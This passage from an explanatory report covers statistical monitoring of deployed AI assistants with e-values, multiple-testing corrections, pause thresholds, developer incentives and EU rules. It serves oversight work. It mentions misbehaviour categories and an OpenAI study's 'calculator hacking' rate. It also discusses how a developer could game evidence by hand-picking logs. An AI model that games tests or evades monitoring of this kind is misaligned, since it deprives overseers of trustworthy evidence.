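If the grades are correct and the sample is random, the reviewers may conclude that the violation rate is above 1%, using a procedure with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The anytime-valid p-value is 1/29, or about 3.5%. This is not the probability that the assistant meets the standard.

The reviewers cannot conclude that the rate is 2.4%, or even that it is above 2%. The confidence sequence still includes 1% because it uses different bets from the alarm account. Both results are valid, and the reviewers should not drop the less convenient one. Each has up to a 5% chance of error, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%.

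The agreed actions call for a filter but not for restricted access. The result also says nothing about enterprise customers, whom the sample excluded.

### Many metrics at once

Most teams monitor more than one kind of violation. The threshold of 400 given earlier for 20 categories of misbehaviour comes from the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted 5% among the categories, giving each 0.25%. The shares need not be equal. A team could reserve 2.5% for the most serious category, whose account would then need to reach only 40, and divide the remaining 2.5% equally among the other 19, whose accounts would each need to reach 760.

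Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm, which may be too strict if reviewers mainly want a reliable list of categories to investigate. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) proposes the *e-BH procedure*, which instead limits the *false discovery rate*. This is the average share of alarms that are false, counted as zero when there are no alarms. "BH" stands for Benjamini and Hochberg, who devised the original procedure for p-values.

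To apply e-BH at the 5% level to K metrics, the team ranks the accounts from richest to poorest. It finds the largest k for which the account at rank k holds at least K/(0.05k), then raises an alarm for the k richest accounts. Suppose these are the five richest of 20 accounts and the others all hold less than 20:

| Rank | Wealth | Wealth required at this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 400 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
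| 3 | 140 | 133 |
| 4 | 110 | 100 |
| 5 | 60 | 80 |

The largest rank that meets its requirement is 4, so e-BH raises four alarms. These include the account at rank 2, although its e-value falls short of 200. An equal Bonferroni correction would raise only one alarm.

If there are k alarms, each false one adds 1/k to the false share. Its account holds at least K/(0.05k), so 1/k is at most 0.05/K times that account's wealth. The false share is therefore at most 0.05/K times the combined wealth of all accounts whose metrics are acceptable. There are at most K such accounts, each with an expected wealth of at most 1, so the average false share is at most 5%.

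Expected values add up however the metrics are related, so e-BH works even when all the grades come from the same conversations. The original procedure for p-values needs independence or a certain kind of positive dependence. But e-BH protects each single metric less well against false alarms than Bonferroni does. If 19 of the 20 categories have obvious problems, the last account has to reach only 20 to raise an alarm, so an acceptable category could have up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, compared with 0.25% under Bonferroni. Bonferroni is the better choice if one alarm could lead to a withdrawal.

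Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* that when reviewers look at all the metrics to decide when to stop, each account must remain valid given the data for every metric, not only its own. Suppose graders check a batch of conversations for fraud on Monday and for malware on Wednesday. If the two often occur together, Monday's grades partly predict Wednesday's. A reviewer who uses Monday's grades to decide when to stop has advance information about the malware account, whose wealth may then no longer be an e-value.

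Wang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if each new set of grades depends on the past only through known features of the new case. Grades within a set may depend on one another in any way. A team can come close to this by drawing conversations at random and grading each one in all categories before anyone sees the results. According to *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025), the team may even stop different metrics at different times if all the accounts are valid given the shared information. The guarantee covers the alarms based on wealth at the time of stopping, but not a list of every category e-BH has ever flagged.

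### Netflix's release tests

Netflix checks new software with *canary tests*, in which a small random group of users receives the new version and another group keeps the old one. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that developers used to repeat ordinary statistical tests during these experiments to catch problems early. In a simulation that compared two identical versions after every new pair of observations, two common tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of 100 runs. The paper's sequential method raised none, partly because it reserves some of its error allowance for data beyond the end of the simulation.

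The sequential test took about 65 seconds to detect longer delays before videos started in one real release, and about 11 seconds to detect a drop in successful starts in another. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the previous approach would have taken 30 minutes or more. A team that grades 100 conversations a day cannot expect this speed, because it requires a huge volume of automatic measurements. But the team could still compare two versions on randomly assigned groups, because a change in what users ask for would affect both groups alike.

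Netflix's test can also stop once the confidence sequence shows that any difference between the two versions is smaller than a tolerance the developers chose in advance. Without such a rule, a test of two identical versions would usually run forever.

In a later article for *ERCIM News*, Lindon writes that a single canary test may monitor hundreds of related metrics, and that these are beginning to include scores from judge models. He recommends e-BH in this case but does not say whether Netflix uses it.

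### When the developer chooses the moment

A developer that reports its own results may know more about the assistant than the reviewers do. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem with drug companies. In its example, a company pays $10 million for a trial that approves an ineffective drug 5% of the time. If approval brings in $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval brings in $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. If there were 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and the trial detected 80% of the effective ones, 56% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

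The false approval rate is 5% in both cases, so a regulator cannot tell from that rate alone whether companies with ineffective products will apply. Bates and colleagues prove that such a company cannot expect to profit if and only if its reward, divided by its entry fee, is an e-value.

The same calculation can set the threshold for a safety claim. Suppose a developer pays $20,000 for monitoring and would earn $2 million from permission to offer its assistant more widely. With a threshold of 20, an unacceptable assistant has up to a 5% chance of passing, so the developer could gain $80,000 on average by submitting one. With a threshold of 100, the expected gain is at most zero, but the safety account needs 611 clean conversations in a row to reach it instead of 397. If a judge model made monitoring ten times cheaper, the threshold would have to rise to 1,000 because a failed attempt would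 cost the developer less.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the result to developers that choose when to stop. If the reward comes at the end, the arrangement deters bad products exactly when the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process.

Reviewers can also grant access in stages and let the developer keep what it has already earned. Chugg and colleagues divide each reward by the wealth required to obtain it and require the results to total no more than the entry cost. If the entry cost is $20,000, reviewers could grant access worth $200,000 at a wealth of 20 and further access worth $1 million at 100, since each stage uses $10,000 of the limit.

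These results assume that the developer cannot tamper with the data, which is a strong assumption when the developer holds the logs. An e-value has no deterrent effect if the developer can hand-pick the conversations used to calculate it. The outside evaluator should therefore control the random sampling of conversations, and the report should include every monitoring run that the developer started, whatever the result.

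### Stopping on weaker evidence when harm is grave

The main objection to such a report is that 5% is the wrong standard for an urgent decision. If violations could seriously injure people, reviewers should not leave an assistant running just because its alarm account has reached only 10.

The objection is right about the decision to pause. Suppose one in ten assistants is bad, with a violation rate of 2%, and the rest are acceptable, with a rate of 1%. The odds are then 9 to 1 that a given assistant is acceptable. Suppose also that leaving a bad assistant running while waiting for more data does three times as much harm as a needless pause. Pausing is then better as soon as the evidence multiplies the odds of a bad assistant by more than 3. In the sample report, this happens on day 3, when the alarm account holds 6.5, even though the probability that the assistant is bad is then only 42%.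 If waiting did more than nine times as much harm as a needless pause, the reviewers should not have released the assistant at all.

If the true violation rate is 2%, lowering the threshold from 20 to 3 brings the decision forward by about five days on average. An assistant with a million conversations a day commits 10,000 more violations per day at 2% than at 1%, so the earlier pause would prevent about 50,000 additional violations.

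A threshold of 3 causes many needless pauses. An acceptable assistant has a 17% to 33% chance of reaching a wealth of 3 at some point, compared with 2.5% to 5% for a wealth of 20. In this example, acceptable assistants would account for 60% to 75% of all pauses with a threshold of 3 and 18% to 31% with a threshold of 20. Lindon and colleagues warn that false alarms make developers search for faults that do not exist and can erode their trust in the tests. If reviewers pause assistants too often, people may likewise stop taking the pauses seriously.

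Given these figures, reviewers should separate the pause from any claim they make afterwards. If they pause the assistant on day 3, they can truthfully report that they acted as a precaution, with an e-value of 6.5. If they announced after every such pause that the assistant had broken its standard, most of their announcements would be false. To claim that the rate exceeds 1%, they still need an e-value of 20.

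The team can keep collecting evidence after a pause by grading conversations it has already sampled, or by leaving the assistant available to a small random group of users who have agreed to the risk. Reviewers could require evidence from the safety account before full service resumes. Pausing the assistant would then be easier than restarting it, which makes sense if the harm is grave.

A low threshold is more dangerous when it gives a developer permission to sell something. Bates and colleagues cite a decision analysis by Isakov and colleagues that recommended significance thresholds from 1% to 30% for different classes of drug. They object that the analysis ignores how looser standards would change companies' behaviour. In their simplified model of US drug approval, a company spends $50 million on two trials and would earn $10 billion from approval. Submitting a placebo loses $44 million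 on average if both trials must succeed, but gains $444 million if one success is enough. A low threshold for a pause creates no such incentive, because no developer profits from having its own assistant paused. A competitor or a hostile reviewer might benefit from a pause, however, so each one should have a recorded reason and a date for review.

For the worst violations, the formal test can raise an alarm as quickly as the critics want. Suppose reviewers tolerate at most one such violation in a million conversations, and the team bets on a rate of one in 10,000. A single violation then multiplies the wealth by 100, which is enough for an alarm if it occurs within about the first 16,000 graded conversations. Monitoring is slow in the running example because the reviewers agreed to tolerate a rate of 1%.

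### Official guidance and developers' practice

Official guidance does not yet tell teams how to write such a report. Rao and colleagues describe validated methods for monitoring deployed AI as "nascent" and found that practitioners lack trusted guidelines and standards. One workshop participant said that uncertainty in monitoring results was "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Another said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly, which is a good reason to list agreed actions in the report. Rao and colleagues suggest that people may be overlooking relevant research from outside AI. The sequential methods used in clinical trials and vaccine surveillance are a good example, although they do not solve the problems of biased graders and unrepresentative samples.

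European law requires monitoring but does not specify how to do it. The lawyer Ian Gauci explains in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (2026) that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data after deployment and use the findings in their risk management. He expects that closing the gap between this duty and current technical methods will require harmonised standards and clearer guidance. The duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it may not cover a general chat assistant. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Providers and standards bodies therefore have some time to agree on what a monitoring report should contain.

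A running report could partly follow OpenAI's study of simulated deployment. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the next reply, and used the graded replies to predict violation rates in 20 categories. They fixed these predictions before inspecting the production data reserved for the comparison, although the predictions reflected a software update made after GPT-5.4's release. They also specified their main hypotheses and scoring rules beforehand, which made it harder to choose a flattering metric afterwards.

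The results that Williams and colleagues published include failures. Their predictions were closer to the actual rates than the previous model's rates were in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was no better. For calculator hacking, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the production system. A team that replays old requests to a paused assistant should expect similar errors.

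The study compares predictions with rates measured after release. A team could turn this comparison into a running report that reviewers use to decide whether to stop, by betting against the developer's prediction. If the team tested the hypothesis that calculator hacking occurs at most 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, and bet on a rate ten times as high, then at the actual rate the test would raise an alarm after about 4,600 to 8,100 graded conversations on average. A judge model could grade that many in a day. The alarm would show that the prediction was too low, but reviewers would still have to decide whether the actual rate was acceptable.
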